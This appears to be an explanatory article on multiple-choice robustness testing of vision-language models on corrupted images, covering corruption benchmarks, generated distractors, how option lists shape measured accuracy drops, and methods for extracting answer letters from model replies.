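# Multiple-choice scoring of multimodal models on corrupted images

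## What is a multiple-choice robustness test, and why is the format used?

A multiple-choice robustness test measures how much worse a multimodal model answers questions about corrupted images than about clean ones. The model gets an image, a question and a short list of lettered answers, and it replies with one letter. The tester asks the same questions about both versions of the images and compares the two scores.

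A multimodal model here means one that takes an image and text as input and returns text. Much of the literature calls this a "vision-language model", or VLM. If asked what is lying on the sofa, such a model may return "cat", "a tabby cat, asleep", or a paragraph about the whole room. This freedom makes the models useful but also makes their answers hard to grade, which is the main reason these tests use lists of options.

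### Corruptions and severities

A corruption is a change that degrades an image but wasn't designed to fool a model, such as blur, noise, fog, heavy compression or clumsy resizing. Most later work copies or extends the set of corruptions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption types to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection that sorts pictures into 1,000 object classes. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), and most imitate something that happens to real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, and motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly. Frost forms when ice crystals coat the lens, and pixelation comes from enlarging a low-resolution image.

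Each type of corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Severity is how strongly the tester applies a corruption, for instance the radius of a blur in pixels or the quality setting of a JPEG file. It does not measure how much the corruption affects the model's performance.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also drew a line between this kind of test and the study of adversarial images. An adversary searches for the one small change that does most harm to one particular classifier, so adversarial robustness is a worst case. Corruption robustness is an average over changes that take no account of the classifier:

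$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, $D$ the distribution of image-label pairs, and $c$ a corruption from the set $C$. One draws a corruption, applies it to the image, and counts how often the classifier still gives the right label.

In 2019, checking whether $f(c(x)) = y$ was easy because an ImageNet classifier can only output one of 1,000 fixed labels. A model that replies in free text can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so someone has to judge whether the reply matches $y$. Having the model choose from a list of options avoids this judgment.

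### Open questions and option lists

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of questions about images, illustrates the difference with the question "How many apples are there in the image?" In the open-ended form, the model may write "4", "four" or "I can see four apples on the table". The multiple-choice form adds a list of options: A. 4; B. 3; C. 2; D. 1. Option A is the key, the option that the scorer counts as correct, and the other three are distractors. A valid item has exactly one correct option, so the distractors must be wrong for that image, but preferably ones that a careless viewer might choose.

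Corruption benchmarks use both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) applied 14 corruptions at five severities to 3,000 images and asked six models open-ended questions about them. They scored each reply against human annotators' answers, giving full credit for any answer that at least three annotators had written. The multi-benchmark test in *CLEAR* (2026) uses both formats. It applies 16 corruptions at three severities to six existing question sets, including MMBench, which is multiple-choice, and another in which GPT-4 grades free-form replies. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) use only multiple choice for their corrupted chemistry and mathematics questions, saying that it makes the measurement "stable and consistent".

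### One test from start to finish

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, preprint, March 2026) includes the most corruptions of any of these tests and shows the procedure most clearly. It alters images in 49 ways. Of these, 42 have a low, a middle and a high severity, which gives 126 settings. Gaussian blur, for example, has a radius of 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 pixels, and JPEG compression has a quality of 80, 50 or 20. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, inverting its colours or removing colour altogether, are either on or off, which brings the total to 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues call all 49 "augmentations", which is a fair term because a mirrored photograph has lost no detail and is a corruption only in a loose sense.

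The questions come from two existing sets, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. Most MMBench questions are about things visible in the picture. MMMU-Pro has professional and university-level questions in 30 subjects, each with ten options. Saxena and colleagues took a 20% sample of each set, balanced across question categories, to keep the number of runs manageable.

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the sample | 869 | 532 |
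| Options per question | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| Accuracy on clean images, nine main models | 85.3% to 90.7% | 31.2% to 42.0% |

Saxena and colleagues drew the 869 items in the first sample from a development split of 4,329, but Liu and colleagues, in a revised description of MMBench, count only 3,217 questions in the whole benchmark and put about 40% of them in that split. One possible explanation is that the file stores each question several times with its options rotated, as MMBench's own scoring method requires. In that case, some of the 869 items would be the same question with its options in a different order, and the sample would provide less independent evidence than its size suggests. The preprint does not discuss this.

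The test covers 11 open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma). The main results come from the nine models that answer directly. Saxena and colleagues separately report results for the other two, which reason at length before answering. A later conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* keeps the same 133 settings and extends the set to 15 models from five families, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini.

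For each question, the model receives the image, the question, the options and an instruction that includes the words "Respond with only the letter of the correct option". Only the image changes between conditions. Each question has a fixed random seed, so every model receives the same noise pattern or blocked-out patch, and a difference between two models cannot come from one receiving an easier corruption.

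The reply is still text, even if it is only one character long. An answer extractor, which Saxena and colleagues write as $g$, maps it to an option. With $M$ for the model, $I_i$ for the image, $Q_i$ for the question with its options and $y_i$ for the key, accuracy on $N$ clean images is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(M(I_i, Q_i)) = y_i\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula is simply the share of questions for which the extracted letter matches the key. For corruption $A_k$ at severity $s$, the damaged image takes the place of the clean one:

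$$\mathrm{Acc}_{A_k,s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(M(A_k(I_i, s), Q_i)) = y_i\,\big]$$

The accuracy drop is the difference between the two, in percentage points:

$$\Delta_{A_k,s} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{A_k,s}$$

Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, correctly answers 90.2% of the 869 questions in the MMBench sample when the images are clean. At the strongest setting of "upsample", a resizing operation, its accuracy falls 30.2 points to 60.0%. That is a loss of roughly 260 correct answers, net of the few questions that change from wrong to right.

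Drops of this size are rare, and they do not follow the severity settings closely. Severe darkening lowers the nine main models' MMBench scores by only 1.6 points on average, while the mildest glass blur (the effect of looking through frosted glass) lowers them by 8.1. The Qwen models even lose fewer points as the severity of glass blur increases, dropping 7.0 at low severity, 5.6 at middle and 4.1 at high. A "high severity" label in a table of results therefore does not show that the corruption is hard for the model.

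### Why designers choose options

Without answer options, a person or program has to decide whether a free-text reply means the same thing as the reference answer. The simplest way is to compare strings, but this can mark correct replies wrong. Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, give an example from GQA, a large set of questions about photographs. The only reference answer to "Who is holding the bat?" is "batter", so a correct reply that uses a different word doesn't match.

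| Reply | Exact match with "batter" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| batter | yes | 1 |
| batsman | no | 0 |
| hitter | no | 0 |

All three replies are right. In multiple-choice form, the question would come with a list of options, such as this invented one: A. batter; B. umpire; C. catcher; D. spectator. A model that would have written "batsman" would easily choose A and score 1.

In a corruption test, a model might answer "batter" for the clean photograph and "batsman" for a blurred copy. Exact matching would count the second answer as an error caused by blur, although the model recognised the same person doing the same thing.

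Luo and colleagues checked 600 GQA questions by hand. In 9.1% of them, a synonym or broader term for the reference answer was also correct, and another 7.0% were worded loosely enough to have several correct answers. When they accepted automatically generated alternatives, the measured accuracy of one model, LXMERT, rose from 60.1% to 64.6%. This remedy is also imperfect, since the accepted answers for "batter" include "player", which a model could give without detecting the bat.

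Newer models do much worse under string rules because they tend to answer in sentences. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, asked GPT-4o questions from VQAv2, another standard open-ended set, and told it to use short words or phrases if possible. Its score was 32% under the official matching code and 88% after human graders corrected the code's mistakes. Across 12 models, the ranking by string rules barely correlated with the ranking by a grader that tracked human judgement (a rank correlation of 0.09). However, the much smaller LLaVA-13B scored about 80% on clean VQAv2 images in the open-ended test by Ishmam and colleagues, which also relies on matching strings. The comparison is rough because the samples and prompts differ, but it fits the explanation that string rules favour models that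 have learned to give short answers.

Such errors generally don't cancel out in a robustness test, even though the test compares each model with itself. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 90% on clean images to 60% on damaged ones, and the scorer rejects half of the correct answers in both cases because of their wording. The reported accuracy then falls from 45% to 30%, a drop of 15 points instead of 30. If the model also words its answers differently when images are damaged, the reported drop can be too large or too small.

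The other way to grade free text is to have a second language model judge it. Such judges can be accurate. The one that Zhang and colleagues built for VQAv2 reached an agreement of 0.95 with human graders, but they object to the cost and instability of this method. When they graded the same long answers with two versions of GPT-4o, released in May and August 2024, both versions ranked the models identically, but the newer one gave scores about 6% higher. It tended to give full marks to nearly correct replies that the older one scored at 0.9. This matters less for measuring an accuracy drop, provided that the same version grades both the clean and the corrupted run. However, drops from papers with different judges are hard to compare, and later researchers may be unable to repeat the grading because developers withdraw old versions.

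The cost of scoring matters more in corruption testing than elsewhere because the same questions are repeated so many times. VLM-RobustBench tests every model on 1,401 questions under 133 corrupted settings, once with clean images and once with no image. That produces about 189,000 replies per model and over two million for the 11 models. A judge would have to read every reply, whereas checking a letter against the answer key costs almost nothing and gives the same result if repeated a year later.

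These are good reasons, and few other formats seem practical for a sweep of 133 settings. But multiple choice can distort a robustness score in several ways. The options can give away information, so somebody who cannot count the apples in a blurred photograph still learns from the list that there are between one and four. Extracting the letter can also be a problem, since a model may write a sentence despite the instruction, and Saxena and colleagues do not specify how $g$ works or what happens to a reply in which it finds no letter. The order of the options matters too, because a model that favours the first option, or the letter A, gains or loses depending on where the correct answer is placed. Finally, random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right however bad the picture is, and a model that can work out some answers from the text alone will do better than that, so accuracy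 has less room to fall than the scale from 0 to 100 suggests.

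## How is an open visual question turned into a list of options?

An open question comes with a reference answer, which can serve as the correct option, so the designer only has to add wrong options, called distractors. The distractors determine how much of the picture a model has to make out, and therefore how much blur or noise will make it fail.

### Writing the distractors

Good distractors take people a long time to write. Zhang and colleagues therefore built AutoConverter (2025), a program that generates them. It takes an image, a question and the correct answer $a$, and produces a set $\mathcal{C}_d$ of $N$ distractors. The full list of options is then

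$$\mathcal{C} = \mathcal{C}_d \cup \{a\}$$

Zhang and colleagues chose $N = 3$ because most multiple-choice tests have four options, and because they expected this number to limit selection bias, a model's preference for certain options regardless of content.

The wrong options, called distractors, should meet two criteria. Correctness means that every distractor is actually wrong, and difficulty means that a model can't rule the distractors out without doing the task. These criteria conflict because the most tempting wrong answer is often nearly right. Many open questions also have several right answers. Luo and colleagues cite a large human study of the VQA and VizWiz question sets (VizWiz has questions from blind people), in which almost half of the questions had more than one possible answer. Any of these other answers could end up in the list as a "wrong" option.

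AutoConverter deals with the criteria through a series of "agents", each of which is GPT-4o with a different prompt:

1. Five proposers write distractors, each for one type of error: a misunderstood concept, a misread image, faulty reasoning, a mistake in handling data, or a bias in the question.
2. A reviewer comments on how plausible and how hard each distractor is. The proposers then revise their distractors and discard any that are too close to the key.
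3. A selector picks the three hardest distractors from the pool.
4. An evaluator compares these three with the key and rates the item from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong confidence that it has only one right answer.
5. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors using the evaluator's comments. This repeats until the rating reaches 4, or for at most three rounds.

The evaluator mainly compares distractors with the key, so it can miss a distractor that differs from the key but is also true of the picture. One converted question asks what a boy is doing and offers "Jumping", "Smiling", "Reading a book" and "Waving". A boy can jump, smile and wave at once, so checking whether this item has a single right answer requires looking at the photograph.

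### How good are the generated questions?

To compare AutoConverter with human writers, Zhang and colleagues used MMMU, a set of exam and textbook questions that already have options. They kept each image, question and correct answer, and replaced only the distractors. Four models, from PaliGemma-3B to Qwen2-VL-7B, then answered each version.

| Distractors | Correctness rating (1 to 5) | Mean accuracy of the four models |
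|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.59 | 41.8% |
| One plain request to GPT-4o for three distractors | 4.59 | 46.0% |
| AutoConverter | 4.69 | 40.7% |
| AutoConverter without the reviewer | 4.64 | 42.7% |
| AutoConverter without the evaluator and refiner | 4.28 | 37.8% |

Lower accuracy means harder distractors, so the full pipeline clearly improves on the plain request. Its advantage over the human writers is much smaller. Two of the four models scored slightly higher with AutoConverter's distractors, which seem about as hard as human-written ones overall. The correctness column should be read with some caution because the refiner is designed to raise the same rating that the table reports.

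The last row shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to question quality. Without the evaluator and refiner, the models' accuracy is lowest, but the correctness rating also falls sharply, so some of their "errors" are probably right answers that were not marked as correct.

Human review is a better check. Zhang and colleagues ran AutoConverter on 9,450 questions from 20 existing datasets, 12 open-ended and 8 already multiple-choice. Six PhD students then checked every question rated below 5 and a random sample of 1,101 questions rated 5.

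| Evaluator's rating | Questions | Share that the students found correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 95% |

The ratings are informative, but the refiner stops at a rating of 4, and about one in six questions with that rating is still faulty. Someone who uses AutoConverter without human checks would keep those questions.

Zhang and colleagues removed the faulty questions they had found and published the remaining 9,018 as VMCBench. If the 5% error rate also holds for the 7,050 top-rated questions that nobody checked, about 350 faulty questions remain, or roughly 4% of the benchmark. The distractors are responsible for less than half of these, since the students traced 59% of all errors to reference answers that were already wrong in the original datasets. Human experts scored 91.7% on VMCBench, and about a quarter of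 their mistakes were on questions that turned out to be ambiguous or unanswerable.

Having GPT-4o write a test that it then takes could bias the results. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions instead, the ranking of the tested models stayed nearly the same (an average rank correlation of 0.90). The models also rank in much the same order on the converted questions as on the open-ended originals graded by GPT-4o. Both comparisons used clean images.

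### Earlier attempts

Designers worried about weak distractors long before AutoConverter. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, describes a test with 18 options per question and warns that any list of options can let a model pick the correct one without really answering the question.

Lu, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Good, Better, Best*, trained a program to find harder distractors by trial and error. For each image and question, it picked three from a pool of 1,516 common wrong answers. Its reward for each distractor was the likelihood an existing question-answering model assigned to that answer being true, or −1 if a separate language model classified it as meaning the same as the key. This reward combines AutoConverter's two criteria into one number.

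In one example from Lu and colleagues, the correct answer is "More windows", and the original distractors include "Snow falling" and "The backyard patio". The program replaced them with "A mirror", "Lights" and "A laptop", and a model that had answered correctly then chose "Lights". Across the Visual7W question set, the new distractors lowered the accuracy of three models by 15.8 to 24.7 points on clean images. By comparison, each of the nine main models that Saxena and colleagues tested on MMBench lost at most a tenth of its clean accuracy, or about nine points, in more than 90% of the 133 corrupted settings. The comparison is rough because Lu and colleagues used much weaker models and tuned the distractors against one of them, but replacing the wrong answers can clearly change a score as much as corrupting the images.

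In a side result, a version of the program without a preparatory training stage lowered the score of the model it trained against from 64.8% to almost zero. With the same distractors, another model's score rose from 55.6% to 86.5%. Options that confuse one model may therefore be easy for another.

### From naming an answer to telling options apart

An open question requires the model to name the answer. A list only requires it to tell $K$ candidates apart, which takes less information from the image. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If $Y$ is the correct option, $Q$ the question and $O$ the list, then the uncertainty that the image still has to remove is

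$$H(Y \mid Q, O) \le \log_2 K$$

Picking the correct answer takes at most 2 bits of information with four options, 3.3 bits with the ten options of MMMU-Pro, and 4.2 bits with 18 options. It takes less if the wording already makes some options unlikely. By contrast, reading a bus number between 1 and 999 without a list of options takes about 10 bits if all numbers are equally likely.

The limit of 2 bits applies to every four-option question, but which 2 bits the image has to supply depends on the distractors.

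Suppose that a photograph shows a bus with the number 43, and that somebody blurs it. The digits run into soft shapes. One can still count them, and one can see that the first digit is too wide to be a 1, but not what it is. Now take two lists:

- 43, 7, 120, 15
- 43, 48, 45, 13

In the first list, the number of digits rules out 7 and 120, and the width of the first digit rules out 15, so the blurred photograph is still clear enough to identify the number with certainty. In the second list, counting digits doesn't help because all four numbers have two. The width of the first digit rules out 13, but choosing between 43, 48 and 45 depends on the exact shape of the last digit, which the blur has destroyed.

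The table gives the expected score of an ideal viewer, who uses all the information left after blurring and guesses among the answers that still fit. For the open question, every number from 1 to 999 is assumed to be equally likely.

| What the blur leaves visible | Open question | 43, 7, 120, 15 | 43, 48, 45, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every digit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The number of digits, and whether the first is a 1 | 1.3% | 100% | 33% |
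| The number of digits only | 1.1% | 50% | 25% |
| Nothing | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

In the second row, accuracy doesn't drop with the first list but drops 67 points with the second, even though the photograph, blur and viewer are the same. A tester using the first list would report that the viewer is robust to this blur, while a tester using the second would report that it fails badly.

The two lists give the same accuracy when the blur leaves everything visible and when it leaves nothing visible. Near distractors therefore make accuracy drop at milder severities without making the final drop larger. A benchmark's severity curve, which shows how accuracy falls as a corruption gets stronger, thus depends on the options as well as the model.

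VMCBench contains both kinds of list, even among questions about the same kind of image. One question asks who wrote the book shown on a cover. Three options are plain names such as "John D. Smith", and the fourth is "Ruth E. McCall BS MT(ASCP)". A viewer who can see only that the author's line is long could pick the fourth, and many would probably pick it without seeing the cover. Another question asks for the title of a test-preparation book. Its options differ in details that a moderate blur could hide, such as "PSAT" or "SAT", "Cracking" or "Crushing", and 2013 or 2014. A question about a number in a photograph offers 21, 25, 22 and 20, much like the second bus list.

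How far apart two options are also depends on the corruption. A VMCBench question about the colour of a wrapped sweet has the options yellow, blue, green and red. These stay far apart even under heavy blur, which leaves a patch of colour, but removing the colour makes the question nearly impossible to answer. Blur would bring the bus-number options closer together, while removing colour would leave them far apart. A designer can't judge the distance from the words alone, and would have to identify which visible feature separates the key from each distractor and check whether the corruption destroys it.

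### Is there evidence for this on corrupted images?

No published study seems to have varied distractor difficulty while also corrupting the images. The bus example shows that distractor distance can greatly change a robustness score, but nobody has measured the size of this effect in existing benchmarks.

Several studies vary either the answer options or the image, but not both together. *DARE* (2024) samples three different sets of four options for the same question, each with one correct answer, and tests whether a model gets the question right every time. This is a separate test from image corruption. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) corrupts the image while keeping the question and options fixed, so that any shift in a model's answers is easier to attribute to the damage. This reasoning is sound for a comparison within one item, but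 a different list of options might give a different drop in score.

*Contextual Fusion For Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested image classifiers on photographs in which only the main object was blurred, and separated similar classes (dog, horse and sheep) from dissimilar ones. It measured how much the background helps a classifier and found a gain in both groups. That result doesn't show how much faster accuracy falls when the classes are similar.

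The best parallel comes from hearing research, where audiologists use both open tests, in which a listener repeats a word, and closed tests, in which the listener picks it from a list. Clopper, Pisoni and Tierney (2006), in *Effects of Open-Set and Closed-Set Task Demands on Spoken Word Recognition*, tried to explain why competition between similar-sounding words had strong effects in open tests but not in closed ones. Their explanation, as summarised in *Interactions between Cognition and Hearing Aid Compression Release Time*, is that a listener with a list has to make only a few comparisons. Competition returns when the words in the list sound alike. In *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect*, listeners with fixed response options did consistently well on interrupted sentences, apparently because fragments of sound were often enough to pick the right option.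 Their scores may have been too close to the maximum to show the effect of the interruptions.

This matches the first bus list closely, though people listening to words are only an analogy for models looking at pictures. A direct test would not be hard to run. Eight of the sets were already multiple-choice, so many of their questions have two lists of options, one by human writers and one by AutoConverter, with the same image and key. Blurring the images and comparing how much accuracy drops under each list would give a first estimate. Since the two kinds of list are about equally hard on clean images, adding a third list with deliberately distant distractors would probably reveal more.

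### When the corruption takes away the answer

AutoConverter's evaluator and the PhD students judged each item using the original image. An item that passes this check may no longer work once the image is corrupted.

The first is that a distractor may become indistinguishable from the key. The bus number is still 43 after the blur, but no viewer could tell it from 48. AutoConverter is prone to this because one of its proposers is designed to write answers that someone would give after misreading the image, and blur causes such misreadings.

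Whether this is a fault depends on what the test is for. A test meant to predict how often a system will be wrong with a dirty camera should keep the item, because lost information is part of the problem. If the aim is to find weaknesses in the model, an item that nobody could answer only adds noise, so a tester would need to know how people score on the same damaged image.

Corrupting an image can remove the answer to a question, although benchmark designers often assume it doesn't. According to *ChEF* (2023), a framework for testing multimodal models, its corruptions don't distort the "core information" of an image, and its centre crop keeps at least 90% of the content. But what counts as core information depends on the question and the options. If the question asks for the number of a bus at the edge of the photograph, the crop may remove it. The 20 corruptions in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language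 Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) are also meant to preserve "the underlying task semantics", but one of them removes the image completely, which can't preserve the answer to a question about what the image shows.

Corrupting an image can also remove the question's answer or change it. One VMCBench question is "What color is the ribbon that the man on the right is holding?", with the options red, blue, yellow and green. Suppose the correct answer is red. In a greyscale copy, the ribbon's colour is no longer visible. Inverting the colours turns the ribbon cyan, which isn't an option, so a model that sees it correctly may choose blue or green. Mirroring the image puts a different man on the right. If his ribbon is blue, the correct answer becomes "blue", but the scorer still counts only "red" as correct.

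Saxena and colleagues include all three of these changes, and score the replies against the original key. Averaged over the nine main models, the accuracy drops were as follows:

| Change | Drop on MMBench (points) | Drop on MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Upside down | 10.3 | 4.2 |

They conclude from the upside-down images that the models rely heavily on objects appearing the usual way up, and from the colour-inverted images that perception tasks depend on absolute colours. Both conclusions may be true, but some of the losses could come from correct descriptions of the altered picture that no longer match the answer key, and the averages don't separate these from real errors. The drop for mirrored images is especially hard to interpret, since mirroring reverses every answer about left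 and right and makes text hard to read.

How a designer repairs a question depends on how the image was changed. If the image was mirrored, the designer can correct the answer key for questions that involve left or right. A colour question about a greyscale image has no correct option, so the designer has to drop the question or add an option such as "cannot tell".

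## How does the scorer get an answer letter out of a reply?

A model may answer a multiple-choice question with a sentence instead of a letter. Answer extraction, the step that maps the reply to an option, can then fail even when the model has chosen correctly. It may fail more often when the image is corrupted.

Suppose a photograph shows a bus, and the options are A. truck; B. tram; C. bus; D. van. Testers have four main ways of getting a letter, and each goes wrong on some replies:

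| Method | What the model writes, or would write | What the scorer records |
|---|---|---|
| Search the text for a letter | "A possible answer could be C" | A, if the program takes the first capital letter that stands alone |
| Have a language model match the reply to an option | "A long vehicle with a row of windows" | Probably "no match" |
| Take the most probable letter as first word | "The vehicle is a bus" | Whichever letter was the likeliest opening, though the model was about to write "The" |
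| Force the reply to be a letter | "The picture is too blurred to tell" | A letter, although the model had no answer |

### Searching the text

A program that searches the reply for an answer letter takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It works well when its patterns fit the replies but very badly otherwise.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) shows how far measured accuracy can fall when a scorer reads only the first character of each reply. The study tested five text-only language models, of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science exam questions. With four prompts that did not ask for reasoning, the models averaged 79.6%. With a fifth prompt, which asked them to reason before answering, the average fell to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Many replies to that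 prompt began with words such as "The" or "Let", and the scorer counted them as wrong whatever answer came later.

Karmakar and Chatterjee then rescored the same replies with a program that looked for phrases such as "the correct answer is" followed by a letter. This change alone raised the average to 75.5%.

The better patterns still failed on some replies from Qwen-2.5-7B because the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model scored 71.0% with pattern matching and 89.6% with a method that made it finish with an answer letter.

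### Using a language model as the extractor

Liu and colleagues combined pattern matching with a language model when they scored MMBench. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A program looks for an option label in the reply. If it finds one, it takes that label as the answer.
2. If it doesn't, it sends the question, the options and the reply to GPT-4, and asks which option is most similar to the reply. The prompt tells GPT-4 to go by literal meaning and not to draw inferences from its own knowledge.
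3. GPT-4 returns the letter of that option. If every option differs significantly from the reply, it returns Z, an extra label that stands for no match. In the prompt's own examples, "a cute teddy bear" matches the option "teddy bear", while "Spider" matches none of the four animals and toys on offer and gets a Z.
4. The program compares the letter with the key.

The first step was enough for the LLaVA models and several others, which gave a readable label more than 99% of the time. Other models did so less often, as these figures from Liu and colleagues show. The figures come from models of 2023 and early 2024, with each question asked once.

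| Model | Replies matched in step 1 | Accuracy with step 1 only | Accuracy with GPT-4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 64.8% | 39.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4v | 91.8% | 81.5% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 93.8% | 73.3% | 76.9% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.5% | 81.8% | 82.6% |

Adding GPT-4 changes the ranking. With pattern matching alone, Qwen-VL-Plus is almost 9 points behind Qwen-VL-Chat, but with the full procedure it is 2.6 points ahead. Pattern matching partly measures whether a model keeps to a format, which has little to do with how well it understands pictures. OpenFlamingo v2, for example, was among the best at following the format but scored among the lowest on the questions.

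To check GPT-4's choices, Liu and colleagues asked volunteers to pick the option by hand for about 420 replies that had failed the first step. GPT-4 matched the volunteers' choice in 91.5% of cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo in about 85%, and InternLM2-7B, a small open model, in 87%.

The 8.5% disagreement rate applies only to replies that reach the second step. As a share of all replies, disagreements would be about 0.7% for GPT-4v and about 3% for VisualGLM. Changing the extractor therefore made little difference to the final scores. VisualGLM's score varied by 1.4 points across four extractors, and the scores of GPT-4v, Gemini Pro Vision and Qwen-VL-Max varied by at most 0.3.

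This method worked much less well in an older study of text-only models. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, checked 1,809 replies from 26 small models by hand. Their pattern-matching script was right on 95% of them, and ChatGPT on only 66%. The two studies differed in their extractors, prompts and replies. In Khatun and Brown's sample, the script had found no answer in 728 replies, usually because there was none. Some models had just repeated the whole list of options. An extractor that tends to pick an answer even when there is none would do badly on such replies.

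Applying an agreement rate from one set of replies to another therefore seems unsafe. Liu and colleagues' volunteers read replies about undamaged images, so the 91.5% agreement rate may not hold for replies about blurred ones, which could contain more hedges.

### Taking the most probable letter

The third method doesn't need a written reply. Before a language model produces its first token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The scorer looks up the probabilities of the option letters and picks the highest:

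$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A, B, C, D\}} P(a \mid \text{prompt})$$

This takes only one step of computation and always gives a letter, but that letter may not be the answer the model would have written.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model's first token can fail to show its answer, which it calls misalignment and misinterpretation. In misalignment, the most likely first token isn't an answer letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, the first token is a valid answer letter but only happens to begin a sentence, as in the paper's example, "A possible answer could be C". The letter A is especially prone to this because it is also an English word, and models may favour certain labels for other reasons.

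The main study of how often the two answers differ is now history, since its models date from 2023. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six text-only models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They compared the most probable first letter with the option chosen in the written reply, which a trained classifier identified. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the results were:

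| Model | Questions on which the two answers differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two extraction methods agree. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two methods gave different answers on about one question in seven, but the scores differ by less than a point because the gains and losses nearly cancel.

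On 414 survey questions about public issues, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%. Refusals explain part of this, since a model still assigns some probability to each letter when it writes that it has no opinion. Llama 2 7B also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written replies scored zero there, while the first-letter method still produced answers.

The most probable answer letter can be hard to interpret when all the letters are very improbable. Khatun and Brown added up the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and for 17 of their 26 models the total was zero or too small to register. They doubt that such models understand the task, and worry about forcing a choice between such small numbers. Cappelletti and colleagues got more encouraging results with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. Its most likely first token was a valid letter for only 9.5% of questions, yet it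 scored 63.1% when they compared just the letters. The ranking of the letters can evidently be sensible even when all of them are improbable, though a tester can't tell from the probabilities alone when it is.

### Forcing a letter

The simplest way to get a letter is to ask for one, as Saxena and colleagues did by instructing models to respond with only the letter. This often helps, but not always. Wang and colleagues tried increasingly strict instructions on the survey questions, and the mismatch fell for five of the six models. They also tried showing the format with an example that ended in "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B then had C as its most probable first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

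Testers can also directly raise the probabilities of the option letters to force the model to produce one. Khatun and Brown tried this, but it failed with their open models. Some answered only "A", and others produced punctuation or fragments such as "Schw".

Prefilling works better. The tester writes the start of the model's reply, such as "The correct option is:", and the model continues it. Cappelletti and colleagues tested this on eight text-only models and 14 question sets, still taking the most probable letter as the answer. Each model's average accuracy rose, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the share of questions on which the most probable token was a valid letter rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. Prefilling doesn't guarantee a letter either, since for Phi-4-14B that share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

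In the same study, adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 70.2% but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's from 65.1% to 58.1%.

Cappelletti and colleagues also compared prefilled answers with freely written ones, which other language models had mapped to options. On three question sets, prefilling was often at least as accurate. They take this as a sign that the two methods are well aligned, but they did not compare the answers question by question. Wang and colleagues' table shows why that comparison matters.

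Guaranteeing an answer letter requires constrained decoding, in which the program allows the model to produce only certain tokens. This was the other method Karmakar and Chatterjee used to repair their scores. They added "Final answer:" to the end of each piece of reasoning and allowed only A, B, C or D to follow. Average accuracy rose from 14.2% to 80.8%, slightly above the average for prompts without reasoning.

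Forcing the model to choose a letter hides cases where it would not have answered. If a picture is too dark to make out, a model that would have written "I can't see anything" must choose an option instead, and the scorer can't distinguish this guess from a real answer.

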